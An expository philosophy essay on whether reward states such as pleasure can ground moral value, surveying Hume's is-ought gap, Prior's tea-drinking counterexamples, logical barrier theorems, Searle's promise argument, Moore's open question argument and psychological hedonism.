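# Whether reward states can ground moral value

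## What would it mean to ground moral value in reward?

Some philosophers hold that ethics rests on the fact that some experiences feel good and others feel bad. People seek pleasure and avoid pain, and they need no moral theory to notice either. If good and bad ultimately consist in such states, then ethics has a basis that psychology and brain science can study. According to the entry *Pleasure* (2005) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this idea was prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries and fell out of favour in the twentieth, though recent science has restored some of pleasure's importance. The standing objection comes from David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step.

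Anyone who wants to ground moral value in reward has to account for two different cases. In the first, a man puts his hand on a hot stove. The pain is awful and makes him pull away, and it is hard to see what else anyone would need to know before calling it bad. In the second, a woman gives up a holiday she has booked to sit with a dying friend. The evenings at the bedside are sad and the holiday would have been more fun, but she seems to care about her friend, not about any state of her own.

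### Three things called reward

The psychologist Edward Thorndike put a cat in a cage where pressing a lever brought food. The cat pressed the lever by chance, got the food, and then kept pressing. "Reward" can mean the food, the brain signal that makes the cat more likely to press again, or the pleasure of eating.

As Schultz (2015) explains in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, nothing in the physics or chemistry of a rewarding object such as food marks it as a reward, and no sense organ has receptors for reward as the eye has for light. Scientists therefore define rewards by how animals respond to them. For Schultz, a reward is anything that makes an individual come back for more. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* defines reward in nearly the same way, as anything an animal will work for. This is a technical use of the word. In ordinary speech,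 a reward is something deserved, or something a person knowingly works towards. The reviewer of Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the Oxford English Dictionary has no example of the psychologists' sense from before twentieth-century behaviourism.

The learning signal is usually a reward prediction error, the reward an agent gets minus the reward it expected. If the cat expects one morsel and gets three, the error is plus two, and the cat presses more. If it expects three and gets three, the error is zero and the cat has nothing to learn. But the third morsel may taste just as good when the cat expected it, so the signal and the pleasure cannot be the same thing.

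When most people call something rewarding, they mean that it gives them felt pleasure. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) treats pleasure as only one component of reward, alongside learning and the motivation to pursue a reward, and reports that these components can occur separately. For example, some crack cocaine addicts scrabble after white granules that they know are not cocaine. Some theorists also allow pleasure to be unconscious. *Pleasure and Desire* counts the signals that sugar and fat send from the gut to the brain as pleasure. For ethics, it is clearer to use "pleasure" only for the felt goodness of an experience, and to leave open whether unfelt signals matter at all.

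The candidates for grounding moral value are reward states, the states of an agent being rewarded, such as pleasure or activity in the brain's reward system, rather than rewarding objects such as food. The choice of state matters a great deal. If moral value lay in prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, then a man whose dinners were always exactly as delicious as he expected would get nothing of value from them, which is hard to believe. Felt pleasure is a much more plausible candidate for value, but prediction error has a better claim to explain behaviour, so an argument that starts with one and ends with the other is no longer about the same state.

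### Feeling good and being good

A desire is a state directed at something, and an intrinsic desire is directed at it for its own sake. The woman has an intrinsic desire that her friend not be alone, but she wants a train ticket only as a means to that. Her well-being is how well her own life goes for her. Something has intrinsic value if it is good in itself, apart from what it leads to. It has moral value if it gives any agent a reason to respond, whoever benefits. If the friend's comfort has moral value, the neighbour across the hall also has some reason to look in.

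These can all vary separately. The woman satisfies a strong desire and gets little pleasure from it. Her well-being may suffer, or she may later count those weeks among the best of her life, and the friend's comfort could be worth having either way.

Barlassina and Hayward (2019) complain in *Loopy Regulations* that philosophers of mind often move too quickly from saying that an experience feels bad to saying that it is bad for the person who has it. Experiences that feel bad may well be bad for us, but Nietzsche and certain religious thinkers seem to have held that suffering is not always bad for us in itself, and G. E. Moore thought that cruel pleasures are not good even for those who enjoy them. Barlassina and Hayward conclude that a theory of how pleasure feels cannot settle the matter and that ethics has to.

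They draw a parallel distinction between senses of the word "reason". Their character Abe keeps eating a brownie because it tastes good. The pleasure motivates him and makes his behaviour intelligible, but whether he *ought* to keep eating is a separate question. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, and an account of what moved Abe may be complete without mentioning one.

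### How reward moves an agent

Reward can contribute to action in at least three ways, and whether "reward moves people" is true depends on which one is meant.

An agent can aim at pleasure or relief from pain. A man who touches a hot stove may pull his hand away before he wants anything, but when he then holds it under the cold tap, he does so to stop the pain. Psychological hedonists think people ultimately pursue only their own pleasure and the avoidance of their own pain. On their account, a woman who sits at a sick person's bedside does so to feel good about having done right, or to avoid guilt.

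Reward can also be a past cause of behaviour. Reinforcement strengthens whatever behaviour came just before it, even without foresight or awareness. Perhaps the woman became the kind of friend who stays because, when she was four, her parents smiled at her small kindnesses. That would help explain why she is at the bedside, but it would not mean that she is there for the sake of a smile.

Reward can also be part of what desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory identifies a desire with a disposition to act, which leaves reward out. On Schroeder's rival theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. He later defended this view with Nomy Arpaly, and Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of their *In Praise of Desire*, summarises it as the view that to desire a thing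 is for it to be the object of the reward system. Other philosophers define desire in terms of pleasure. Carolyn Morillo holds that episodes of pleasure are themselves desires. In *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, Smithies argues that to desire that something be so is to be disposed, when one imagines it, to feel pleasure in what one imagines.

On Schroeder's theory or Smithies's, the woman's desire can be about her friend. Reward is part of what makes up the desire, but she wants her friend to have company and comfort. An argument that what people pursue for its own sake is good can establish the value of pleasure only if pleasure is what they pursue. If reward is merely a past cause of the woman's caring, or part of it, the same argument supports the value of her friend not being alone.

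### From reward to "ought" in four steps

The case for basing moral value on reward, laid out in full, goes like this:

1. Reward states move agents.
2. Reward states are good for the agent who has them.
3. Reward states are good whoever has them.
4. Agents therefore ought to promote reward states.

The same reasoning applies to displeasure, with the signs reversed. The man's pain at the stove motivates him and is bad for him. It is also bad that anyone should be in such pain, so a bystander who can turn off the burner ought to do so.

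Value words first appear in step 2. Step 1 is a psychological claim, and experiments can provide evidence for or against it. It doesn't imply that being moved is good, or that the agent is better off for it. Neuroscientists do write about the "value" of rewards, but Schultz uses the word for a quantity inferred from an animal's choices, roughly how strongly it prefers one thing to another. Experimenters can measure how strongly a rat prefers cocaine to food without learning whether cocaine is good for the rat.

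A philosopher can build value into step 1 by definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure, the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick looked for a single feeling common to all his pleasures and could not find one. He proposed instead that experiences count as pleasant because the person having them apprehends them as desirable in themselves. This definition makes step 2 look easy, but the observation that pleasure moves people is then no longer neutral, since calling a state a pleasure already describes it in terms of its worth. The claim about value now comes earlier in the argument and needs just as much defence.

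Each move down the list needs a bridge principle, a premise that links a description to a value or one kind of value to another. For the move from step 1 to step 2, someone might propose that whatever moves an agent for its own sake is good for that agent. The addicts on the floor among the white granules are a problem for this principle, because something moves them powerfully but it is hard to say what good it does them. The next move needs the principle that what is good for someone is good, full stop. Yet a win at chess is good for the winner, and other people have no obvious reason to want it. Step 4 introduces "ought". A person could agree that pleasure is good whoever has it and still deny that the woman should go on holiday if the beach would produce more of it.

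The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham addressed most of this question in the short first chapter of his *Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He begins by claiming that nature has placed mankind under "two sovereign masters, pain, and pleasure", which both "point out what we ought to do" and "determine what we shall do". The first claim is normative and the second is psychological, and either could be true without the other. People might pursue only pleasure and be wrong to do so, or pleasure might be the only good thing even though people often pursue something else. Barlassina and Hayward accept that pleasure and pain help to govern behaviour, but they doubt the claim that pleasure and pain determine it, and they doubt the normative claim even more.

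Later in the chapter, Bentham writes that a thing is in an individual's interest when it adds to the sum of his pleasures or reduces the sum of his pains. He calls the community a "fictitious body" whose interest is the sum of its members' interests, and he concludes that an act that serves this sum ought to be done, or at least is not wrong to do. The step from the individual to the community is weak, because a person is motivated by his own pleasure and pain, and adding up everyone's does not by itself give him a reason to serve the total. Schultz also describes the preferences behind reward value as private and incomparable between individuals, which would make the total hard to calculate.

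Bentham thought the principle of utility could not be directly proved and did not need to be, since a chain of proofs has to begin somewhere. He also claimed that "ought" and "right" have a meaning only when people use them in line with utility. If that is true, the meanings of these words would let him move from claims about pleasure to claims about what we ought to do. But this claim about meaning is also a bridge principle, and readers who use the words differently would need a reason to accept it.

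### Grounding without deduction

A defender of the four steps can admit that no step follows logically from the one before, and claim instead that facts about reward *ground* facts about value.

Grounding is a relation between facts, the one people have in mind when they say that one thing holds "in virtue of" another. It differs from logical consequence, which holds when the form of an argument rules out true premises with a false conclusion. Some philosophers dismiss phrases like "in virtue of" as obscure, but Rosen (2010), in *Metaphysical Dependence*, urges tolerance because they make perfectly good sense by ordinary standards and may be useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaphysical Grounding* gives the stock example of a bowl that is brittle in virtue of the ionic bonds between its atoms. The bowl's brittleness consists in those bonds, which do not cause it in the way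 that a hammer causes a crack.

One truth can guarantee another without grounding it. Necessarily, if something is pious then 2 + 3 = 5, because 2 + 3 = 5 whatever else is the case. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in discussing Plato, nobody thinks that 2 + 3 = 5 because something is pious. A truth can also ground another that doesn't follow from it by logic alone. A chemist could list every bond in the bowl without using the word "brittle". The list would state what makes the bowl brittle, but deducing "the bowl is brittle" from it would take a further premise, that things with such bonds break easily.

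A hedonist can say the same about the stove. On this view, the man's state is bad in virtue of how it feels, even though we can't deduce that it is bad from a description of the feeling. The hedonist thus accepts Hume's point about deduction, the word Hume uses in the passage that Woods and Maguire quote, while still basing value on facts.

It does not answer Hume's followers, though. According to *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics*, what matters to metaethics in "no ought from is" is the thesis that non-ethical facts alone never fully ground an ethical fact, rather than any thesis about logic. That contradicts what the hedonist has just said. The word "fully" is important here. If the man's pain is bad because of how it feels *together with* a principle that pain of this kind is bad, then the feeling is only part of the ground, and the other part is already a value claim. For the basis to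 be wholly factual, the feeling must make the pain bad by itself, and the principle must be merely a description of that fact.

Even that would not settle whether goodness is a natural property. Moore and his followers, the non-naturalists, hold that goodness is not part of the natural world that the sciences describe. Yet *What is Moorean Non-naturalism* argues that they can consistently accept that natural facts fully ground every particular normative fact, because they disagree with naturalists about the essence of normative properties, such as what it is to be good. Both sides could therefore agree that the burn is bad because it hurts.

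Reward is one of several proposed sources of an agent's reasons. *Varieties of Normative Explanation* mentions people who variously trace those reasons to what the agent desires, what she would rationally will, or objective goods. On these views, the woman at the bedside has reason to stay because she wants her friend to have company, because she would want it if she were fully rational, or because company at the end of life is good. A reward theorist can appeal instead to the friend's fear easing when someone takes her hand, which is a change in the friend's reward states. This explanation need not mention the woman's own pleasure, and she can respond to her friend's relief without thinking about reward.

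## What does the gap between "is" and "ought" rule out?

Hume's remark about "is" and "ought" is the last paragraph of *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the section that opens Book 3 of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume writes that every moral system he has met starts by proving that God exists or by making observations about human affairs. Then suddenly every sentence has an "ought" instead of an "is". Hume asks authors to notice this change and explain it. He also wants them to say how "ought" can be a "deduction" from relations that are entirely different from it, which "seems altogether inconceivable" to him. He thinks a little attention to this would "subvert all the vulgar systems of morality".

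The case for reward starts by observing that people pull their hands off hot stoves and ends with an "ought", so it looks like the kind of argument Hume had in mind. How serious a problem this is depends on what he was denying, which scholars dispute.

### What Hume meant

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, most twentieth-century readers took Hume to be making the logical point that no "ought" follows validly from premises that contain only "is". R. M. Hare, who endorsed the thesis, called it Hume's Law. People usually extend it to all value words, which matters here because "good" appears in step 2 of the reward argument, before any "ought". Francis Snare points out that on this reading Hume assumes that no purely factual claim is already an evaluation. A hedonist who thinks that "this is agony" both describes and evaluates would not accept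 that assumption.

Pigden, in *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, finds support for the logical reading in Hume's vocabulary. Hume complains about the "copulations" of propositions, a word that Pigden says refers to sex everywhere else in Hume's work. Here it refers to the copula, the logicians' term for the word that joins subject to predicate. Logicians of the time held that a valid argument's conclusion is already contained in its premises, so an "ought" that isn't in the premises can't appear in the conclusion. Pigden thinks this is a fairly modest point. Hume seems to have defined virtue as whatever gives a suitable spectator a feeling of approval. If so, he was hardly denying that facts *together with definitions* can yield moral conclusions.

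In 1959 Alasdair MacIntyre argued that Hume was only asking for an explanation of the step from "is" to "ought", and that Hume thought he could supply it. Botwinick explains in *Hume on Is-Ought* that MacIntyre takes "seems" at face value, so that the step merely seems inconceivable, and takes "deduction" loosely, to mean any inference. On this reading, Hume could move from a fact to an "ought" through a premise about what people agree is in the public interest, because that agreement is part of what "ought" means.

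In *Laying Down Hume's Law*, Qu doubts that this fits the text. Telling a colleague that his paper needs an argument for one of its premises doesn't subvert the paper. Hume also issues a very similar challenge about induction, the practice of inferring what we haven't observed from what we have. He asks his opponents to produce their reasoning, and he clearly believes they have none.

Other readers think Hume was arguing only against the rationalists, philosophers such as Samuel Clarke. UC Davis's *Notes on Hume's Treatise* report that Clarke compared assent to clear cases of good and evil with assent to obvious truths of geometry. Most of the section is about the rationalists. Hume argues that if the wrongness of killing a parent lay in an abstract relation between killer and victim, a sapling that outgrew and destroyed its parent oak would be guilty too. According to Pigden, the is-ought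 paragraph completes the case against the rationalists. Hume had already argued that no moral truth is self-evident, but he still had to rule out John Locke's suggestion that people might prove moral truths from self-evident truths of some other kind.

A reward theorist might welcome this reading, but if Pigden is right, it doesn't exempt their theory, because Hume attacked the rationalists with a general principle about deduction that applies to everyone else as well. The principle applies even though the sapling is no counterexample to a theory that makes pain bad, since an oak feels no pain, and few people who appeal to pain claim to prove ethics like geometry. Geoffrey Hunter offered a reading that would exempt some theories. Botwinick reports him as saying that for Hume a moral judgment just states the speaker's feelings, so there is no gap to cross unless one thinks moral judgments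 do something more. Hunter himself saw the drawback that if one man says a killing horrifies him and another says it doesn't bother him, both reports can be true and the two men haven't disagreed.

Qu's own reading, the most demanding, is that Hume rules out both inductive and deductive inference from "is" to "ought". The stove example shows why someone might think so. After a thousand painful burns, we can reasonably expect the next one to hurt. But we can expect it to be *bad* only if we have already counted the earlier ones as bad, and we didn't learn to do that by induction.

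### Did Hume break his own rule?

MacIntyre's best evidence was that Hume himself seems to take the forbidden step from "is" to "ought". Qu's example is Hume's attack on the "monkish virtues", such as celibacy, fasting, penance and humility. Hume says these qualities are harmful and disagreeable to the people who have them and to others, and concludes that they are vices. The argument from reward takes the same step when it infers that a way of living is bad because it makes people miserable.

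Some of Hume's defenders reply that he was only describing the psychology behind our moral judgments. Qu finds this unconvincing, because many of Hume's contemporaries counted humility as a virtue, and Hume was telling them they were wrong. Hume also hoped that his ethics would help improve people's lives.

W. D. Hudson gave a better reply in 1964, and Qu adopts it. Hume's argument has an unstated premise, that qualities harmful and disagreeable to their possessor and to others are vices. With this premise added, the argument is valid and has a moral claim among its premises, so it does not derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Hume nearly states the premise shortly before he criticises the monks, when he says that personal merit consists entirely in qualities that are useful or agreeable to oneself or others.

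MacIntyre considered this reply and thought the extra premise would be a "compressed definition", not a moral principle. If he was right, Hume gets from facts to values through the meaning of the word "vice". But a monk could understand the word, agree that fasting makes him miserable, and still insist that fasting is a virtue. He doesn't seem to be misusing the word, which suggests that the premise is a moral principle.

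### Prior's tea-drinkers

Whatever Hume meant, the thesis that no "ought" follows from an "is" may be false. In 1960 the New Zealand logician Arthur Prior published a set of counterexamples to it in *The Autonomy of Ethics*. Pigden (2025), in a review of *Barriers to Entailment*, boils them down to two arguments. The first has a single premise:

- Tea-drinking is common in England.
- So either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

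This is valid, because an "either-or" statement is true as soon as one side of it is. The second argument uses the same statement as a premise:

- Tea-drinking is not common in England.
- Either it is common there or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
- So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

This is also valid, since ruling out one side of an "either-or" leaves the other. If the "either-or" statement is a moral claim, the first argument reaches a moral conclusion from a plain fact about tea. If it isn't, the second argument reaches a moral conclusion from two premises that aren't moral. Either way, Prior seems to have a counterexample to Hume's Law that uses only elementary logic.

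These arguments don't give anyone a reason to shoot New Zealanders. Their first premises contradict each other, so they can't both be true. And if tea-drinking really were rare in England, we would have no reason to believe the "either-or" statement unless we already thought that New Zealanders ought to be shot. So there seems to be something right about Hume's Law, and several logicians have tried to state it in a form that Prior's examples don't refute.

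### Hedgehogs and pensions

Pigden's own repair, from 1989, treats Hume's Law as a special case of the old idea that we can't get more out of logic than we put in. If we replace "ought to be shot" with "are hedgehogs" in the conclusion of Prior's first argument, the argument is still valid: if tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden calls a term *vacuous* if we can replace it like this without making the argument invalid. He proved that if a non-logical term occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, it is vacuous in the conclusion. In Prior's second argument, the moral phrase isn't vacuous in the conclusion, but it already occurs in the premises.

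This result covers "good" as well as "ought", so it applies to the step from "reward states move agents" to "reward states are good for the agent who has them". Because "good" appears only in the conclusion, the step would stay valid, if it were valid at all, when we replaced "good" with "boring". But "reward states move agents, so reward states are boring for the agent who has them" is plainly invalid, which means the original step is invalid too. The test works equally well for conclusions about hedgehogs or boredom, so it doesn't show that value is special.

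The theorem applies only to non-logical words, but in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, "ought" is a logical word like "not". So Pigden has to deny that deontic logic is really logic. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell (2022) thinks this is too restrictive, because the people who argue about Hume's Law don't seem to have such a narrow idea of what follows from what.

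Gerhard Schurz's repair, in his 1997 book *The Is-Ought Problem*, allows "ought" to be a logical word. Schurz proved that if "ought" occurs in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in the premises, we can replace everything that "ought" governs with anything else and the argument stays valid. Prior's first argument concludes that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot. It would be just as valid with "get a pension" in place of "be shot", so we can't use it to decide what to do.

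Schurz's theorem has conditions too. According to Pigden, it covers only logics that don't have a bridge principle from "is" to "ought" built into them. It also requires a list, drawn up in advance, of which words are normative. Russell objects that the two sides often disagree about which words those are. For example, if Sidgwick was right that to call an experience pleasant is to say that the person having it apprehends it as desirable, it isn't obvious whether "pleasant" is normative.

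### Shifting the standards

Restall and Russell (2010), in *Barriers to Consequence*, dropped the list of words and asked how the truth of a sentence depends on the norms. They also noticed that Hume's Law resembles the principles that you can't derive a claim about everything from claims about particular things, or a claim about the future from claims about the past. Prior's trick works against these principles too. For example, "Moore was a member of this club" entails "either Moore was a member of this club or there will be a climate catastrophe".

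They called a sentence normative only if, in every situation where it is true, some change in the norms would make it false. This definition let them prove a barrier without exceptions, but it leaves Prior's "either-or" statement neither normative nor descriptive. The statement isn't normative because no change in the norms can make it false where tea-drinking is common, and it isn't descriptive because a change in the norms can make it false where tea-drinking is rare. Peter Vranas objected that the barrier therefore doesn't apply to such statements, although "if tea-drinking isn't common in England, all New Zealanders ought to be shot" certainly sounds like a moral claim. Schurz objected that they had proved nothing about logics that combine "ought" with "can", where some of the most interesting counterexamples arise.

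Russell's later theorem deals with both objections. It uses models, which are simplified pictures of how things might be. Each model contains a set of possible worlds, including the actual world and at least one that Russell calls "superb", meaning that everything there is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that p" is true in a model if p is true at every superb world. A norm shift changes which worlds are superb and nothing else. A sentence is normative if it is true in at least one model and a norm shift of that model makes it false.

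Suppose a model has two worlds. In both, a man has burnt his hand and it hurts. In the first world a bystander cools the burn, and in the second nobody does. If only the first world is superb, "the bystander ought to cool the burn" is true. If we change the norms so that only the second is superb, it is false. "The burn hurts" is true either way, so it doesn't entail "the bystander ought to cool the burn".

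The general theorem is that non-normative premises never entail a normative conclusion *unless* every norm shift of every model of the premises makes the conclusion true. The proof takes only a few lines:

1. Suppose the exception doesn't apply. Then there is a model where the premises are true, and some norm shift of it makes the conclusion false.
2. The premises aren't normative, so they are still true after the shift.
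3. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, and the argument is invalid.

Prior's first argument falls under the exception. As long as tea-drinking is common in England, the "either-or" statement is true whatever the norms are. Together, the premises of the second argument are normative. If tea-drinking is rare, only the norms can make the "either-or" statement true, and different norms would make it false.

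The exception also covers a counterexample that George Mavrodes published in 1964. Many philosophers think that "ought" implies "can". If so, "nobody can undo the burn" entails "it is not the case that somebody ought to undo the burn", which seems to derive a norm from a fact. In Russell's terms, if the burn isn't undone in any possible world, it isn't undone in any superb one, however we choose the superb worlds.

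Every valid argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion falls under the exception. The conclusions of these arguments hold whichever worlds are superb, so they can't give anyone a reason to prefer one set of standards to another. An argument that we ought to relieve pain rather than ignore it has to provide such a reason, so the exception doesn't help it.

### What the theorem leaves open

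A hedonist can object that the burn example allowed a world to count as superb even though a man in it is left in pain for nothing. She thinks no such world could be superb. Suppose she restricts her logic to models in which the facts about pleasure and pain determine which worlds are superb. Then "the burn hurts", together with a full description of the options, might entail that the bystander ought to cool the burn.

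Russell's theorem would still be true of this logic, but only trivially. The norms couldn't change while the facts stayed fixed, so no sentence would count as normative. Russell acknowledges that changing the logic also changes which sentences fall on each side of the barrier, and that the new sorting may be implausible or futile. The theorem therefore can't refute the hedonist. It does show that her view isn't a truth of ordinary deontic logic, but she probably never claimed it was.

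In his review of Russell's book, Pigden says that no "ought" follows from an "is" for essentially the same reasons that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past. Nobody infers from this that there are no facts about the future, so the gap between "is" and "ought" doesn't support the idea that moral claims aren't factual. Many philosophers hold that the moral facts can't differ unless some other facts do. Pigden says that this doesn't threaten Hume's Law, because a principle such as "if someone is in agony, that is bad" isn't a truth of logic even if it is necessarily true.

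### Searle's promise

In 1964 the American philosopher John Searle tried to derive an "ought" from an "is" without any tricks involving "or". He relied on the meaning of the word "promise":

1. Jones says, "I hereby promise to pay you, Smith, five dollars."
2. Jones has promised to pay Smith five dollars.
3. Jones has placed himself under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
4. Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith five dollars.
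5. Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars.

Searle added further premises that he took to be factual or true by definition, such as that Jones is speaking seriously, not rehearsing a play, and that nothing has since released him from his promise. But the argument depends mainly on the step from line 2 to line 3. Searle thought this step was true by definition, because to promise is to place oneself under an obligation.

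The main objection, which Hare pressed, is that the definition relies on a hidden rule that anyone who says these words in these circumstances thereby acquires an obligation. An anthropologist can report that a society has this rule without accepting it herself. From that report, she can conclude only that Jones ought to pay *according to the rules of promising*. To conclude that he ought to pay, without that qualification, she has to accept the rules, and then she has taken a moral position of her own. Similarly, the old code of duelling said that a gentleman who was insulted ought to challenge the man who insulted him, but hardly anyone today would conclude that he ought to have done it.

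Searle could reply that nobody can sincerely say "Jones promised" and leave open whether Jones is obliged. Even if so, a critic can refuse to say it. She can report that Jones made certain sounds and that his neighbours now expect five dollars, and ask why that obliges him. If saying "Jones promised" already commits the speaker to the view that Jones is obliged, line 2 already contains the "ought".

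Even if Searle's argument works, a reward theorist can't easily copy it. Jones made a promise within a social practice of promising, but neither the man at the stove nor the bystander has made any commitment. A hedonist could define pain as a feeling which there is reason to relieve, but she would then have to show that the man's feeling is pain in that sense, and not merely something he hates.

### Moore's open question

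In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore also argues against defining "good" as "pleasant". If the two words meant the same thing, asking whether pleasure is good would be asking whether pleasure is pleasant, which nobody could seriously wonder about. But people who know what both words mean do seriously wonder whether every pleasure is good, for example when someone enjoys watching a bullfight. Because the question is open, Moore concludes that "good" doesn't mean "pleasant".

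Moore thought the same test would defeat any other definition of "good". If someone proposes that "good" means "what we desire to desire", we can grant that we desire to desire something and still sensibly ask whether it is good. He concluded that goodness is a simple, indefinable property, which led him to non-naturalism.

One weak point in this argument is that a definition can be correct without being obvious. Someone who has used the word "circle" all her life may need a moment to agree that all the points on a circle are the same distance from its centre. Similarly, a question may feel open only because we haven't finished thinking about it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that attention to pleasure itself settles whether pleasure is good, because we get our concept of goodness from such experiences.

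A more popular reply, which draws on work by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s, is that goodness could turn out to be pleasure even though, as Moore argued, "good" and "pleasant" don't mean the same thing. "Water" doesn't mean "H2O" either. People used the word for thousands of years before anyone had heard of hydrogen, and a competent speaker could have wondered whether water was H2O. Yet water is H2O, and chemists discovered this by studying the substance, which they couldn't have done just by thinking about the word.

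I think most philosophers would accept this much, and it does block Moore's move from a difference in meaning to a difference in property.

 

The comparison with water doesn't show that goodness is pleasure, only that Moore hasn't ruled it out. Chemists could analyse water because everyone already agreed roughly on how to describe it, as the clear liquid that fills rivers and quenches thirst. To investigate goodness the same way, we would need a similar description of "good". If good is whatever people are drawn to, psychologists can investigate what fits that description, and some reward state might be a strong candidate. But the addicts searching the floor for cocaine are drawn to something too, and we can still ask what is good about it. If good is instead whatever there is reason to pursue, that question goes away, but psychologists can no longer tell us what fits the description. The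 hedonist still has to argue that pleasure is worth pursuing.

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons raised a related problem in the early 1990s. Imagine a distant planet where the rivers contain a different liquid, which the inhabitants call "water". When they say that water isn't H2O, they are talking about something else, so they aren't disagreeing with us. Now suppose that their use of "good" tracks the keeping of certain rules, while ours tracks pleasure. When they call a painful act of duty good and we call it bad, it seems that we *do* disagree. If so, the reference of "good" can't be fixed just by whatever lies behind each community's use of the word, and "good" differs from "water" in an important way.

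### Four gaps

These arguments concern at least four different gaps between reward and value, and a theory can cross some of them without crossing others.

Prior, Schurz and Russell worked on the logical gap between "is" and "ought". A reward theorist does not need to cross it, just as a chemist does not need to deduce "brittle" from a list of the chemical bonds in a bowl.

Pigden separates what follows by logic alone from what follows with the help of definitions. The conceptual gap remains if even definitions aren't enough to get from "is" to "ought", and Moore argued that they never are. If the reply about water works, a reward theorist can accept this gap too, since goodness could be pleasure even if "good" doesn't mean "pleasure".

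The metaphysical gap is about grounding, and the reward theorist has to deny it. If the feeling of a burn isn't enough by itself to make the burn bad, then value doesn't rest on reward alone.

The epistemic gap concerns how anyone could find this out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reading on which this was Hume's real concern. On that reading, nobody can first discover virtue and vice by reasoning from other facts, because the discovery takes a feeling of approval or disapproval. But once people have moral concepts, they can draw moral conclusions from facts about how character traits affect observers' feelings. A reward theorist also has to cross this gap if she wants to claim that her theory is known to be true. Pain might make things bad even if nobody could ever tell that it did, but then she would have no grounds for saying so.

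She can get past the logical gap simply by adding a bridge principle:

- The man's burn hurts.
- Whatever hurts is, to that extent, bad for the one it hurts.
- Therefore, the man's burn is, to that extent, bad for him.

This argument is valid, and it doesn't depend on any definition of "bad", so the conceptual gap is no obstacle either. But the second line is now a premise like any other. If it states a further fact that must be added to the feeling to make the burn bad, the metaphysical gap is still there. If it only describes what the feeling does by itself, we still need to explain how anyone can know it is true.

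Hume pressed this question against William Wollaston, who held that wrong acts are wrong because they are a kind of falsehood. On this view, a thief who uses stolen goods as his own in effect falsely declares that they are his. In a footnote to the section on moral distinctions, Hume offers to grant the whole theory if Wollaston can give him a plausible reason why such a falsehood is immoral. Without one, he says, "you will find yourself in the same difficulty as at the beginning." A reward theorist who appeals to pain instead of falsehood must likewise explain why causing pain is immoral.

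Pain looks like a better place than falsehood to stop asking for reasons. Botwinick quotes a passage from Hume's later *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* in which Hume asks a man why he exercises. The man exercises to stay healthy, and he wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If we then ask why he hates pain, Hume says, he can't give any reason. Botwinick takes Hume to be moving from reasons to causes here. The questions stop because human beings are built to avoid pain, not because someone has produced a reason that needs no support.

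But a cause of this kind explains why people stop asking, and doesn't show whether they are right to stop. Botwinick recognizes that laws of human nature let us predict that someone *will* judge an act to be good, but don't establish whether the judgment is correct. He thinks Hume closes the gap by counting a moral judgment as correct if it comes from the sympathy of a fairly disinterested spectator. That is another bridge principle, and we can ask what justifies it too.

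If you ask one of the addicts on the floor why he wants the white granules, he will run out of reasons too. Most people think the man with the burn has found something really bad, while the addict has found nothing good. To justify her principle, a reward theorist has to explain this difference, and she can't do that by pointing out that both men are strongly moved.

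## Do people act only for pleasure?

Step 1 of the argument from reward is that reward states move agents. This is obviously true of a man who holds his burnt hand under a cold tap to relieve the pain. Psychological hedonists think all actions are motivated by pleasure or relief in this way. If they are right, and a woman sits at her friend's bedside to relieve her own distress at the thought of her friend lying there alone, then anything else that gave her the same relief would serve her purpose equally well.

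Anyone who bases value on what people pursue needs a separate reason for singling out pleasure if people also pursue other things.

### What hedonists claim

Most desires depend on other desires, as the woman's desire for a train ticket does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* points out that not every desire can depend on another, or the chain of desires would run in a circle or never end. The desires at the end of the chain are intrinsic desires, which psychologists usually call ultimate desires.

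Psychological hedonism holds that every intrinsic desire, meaning a desire for something for its own sake rather than as a means to something else, is a desire for one's own pleasure or for the absence of one's own displeasure. If a woman wants, for its own sake, that her friend feel less afraid, then psychological hedonism is false, because her desire is about her friend's feelings rather than her own.

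Psychological egoism is the broader claim that all intrinsic desires are self-interested. Wanting to be rich or famous counts as self-interested even if the person doesn't want it for pleasure. A poet who wants, for its own sake, to be read after her death is a counterexample to hedonism but not clearly to egoism. Some desires are hard to classify. Stephen Stich and his colleagues give the example of wanting to be *the one* who relieves a friend's suffering, which seems to be partly about the friend and partly about oneself.

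Altruism, in this debate, is the claim that people sometimes have an intrinsic desire for someone else's well-being. Egoism and altruism could both be false. In 1726 the English bishop Joseph Butler pointed out that a vengeful man wants his enemy to suffer. This desire isn't for the enemy's good, and it needn't be for the man's own good either, since people ruin themselves for revenge. The same is true of wanting great works of art to survive, or wanting to do one's duty. A single intrinsic desire of this kind would refute hedonism, even if altruism were false.

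Psychological hedonism is easily confused with a weaker claim. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) distinguishes strong hedonism, on which pleasure is always the goal, from weak hedonism, on which reaching a goal always brings pleasure. Weak hedonism could be true even if people had goals other than pleasure. A man who drives to work burns petrol every morning, but he doesn't drive in order to burn petrol. Likewise, a woman sitting with her friend may feel glad when the friend falls asleep peacefully, without having sat there in order to feel glad.

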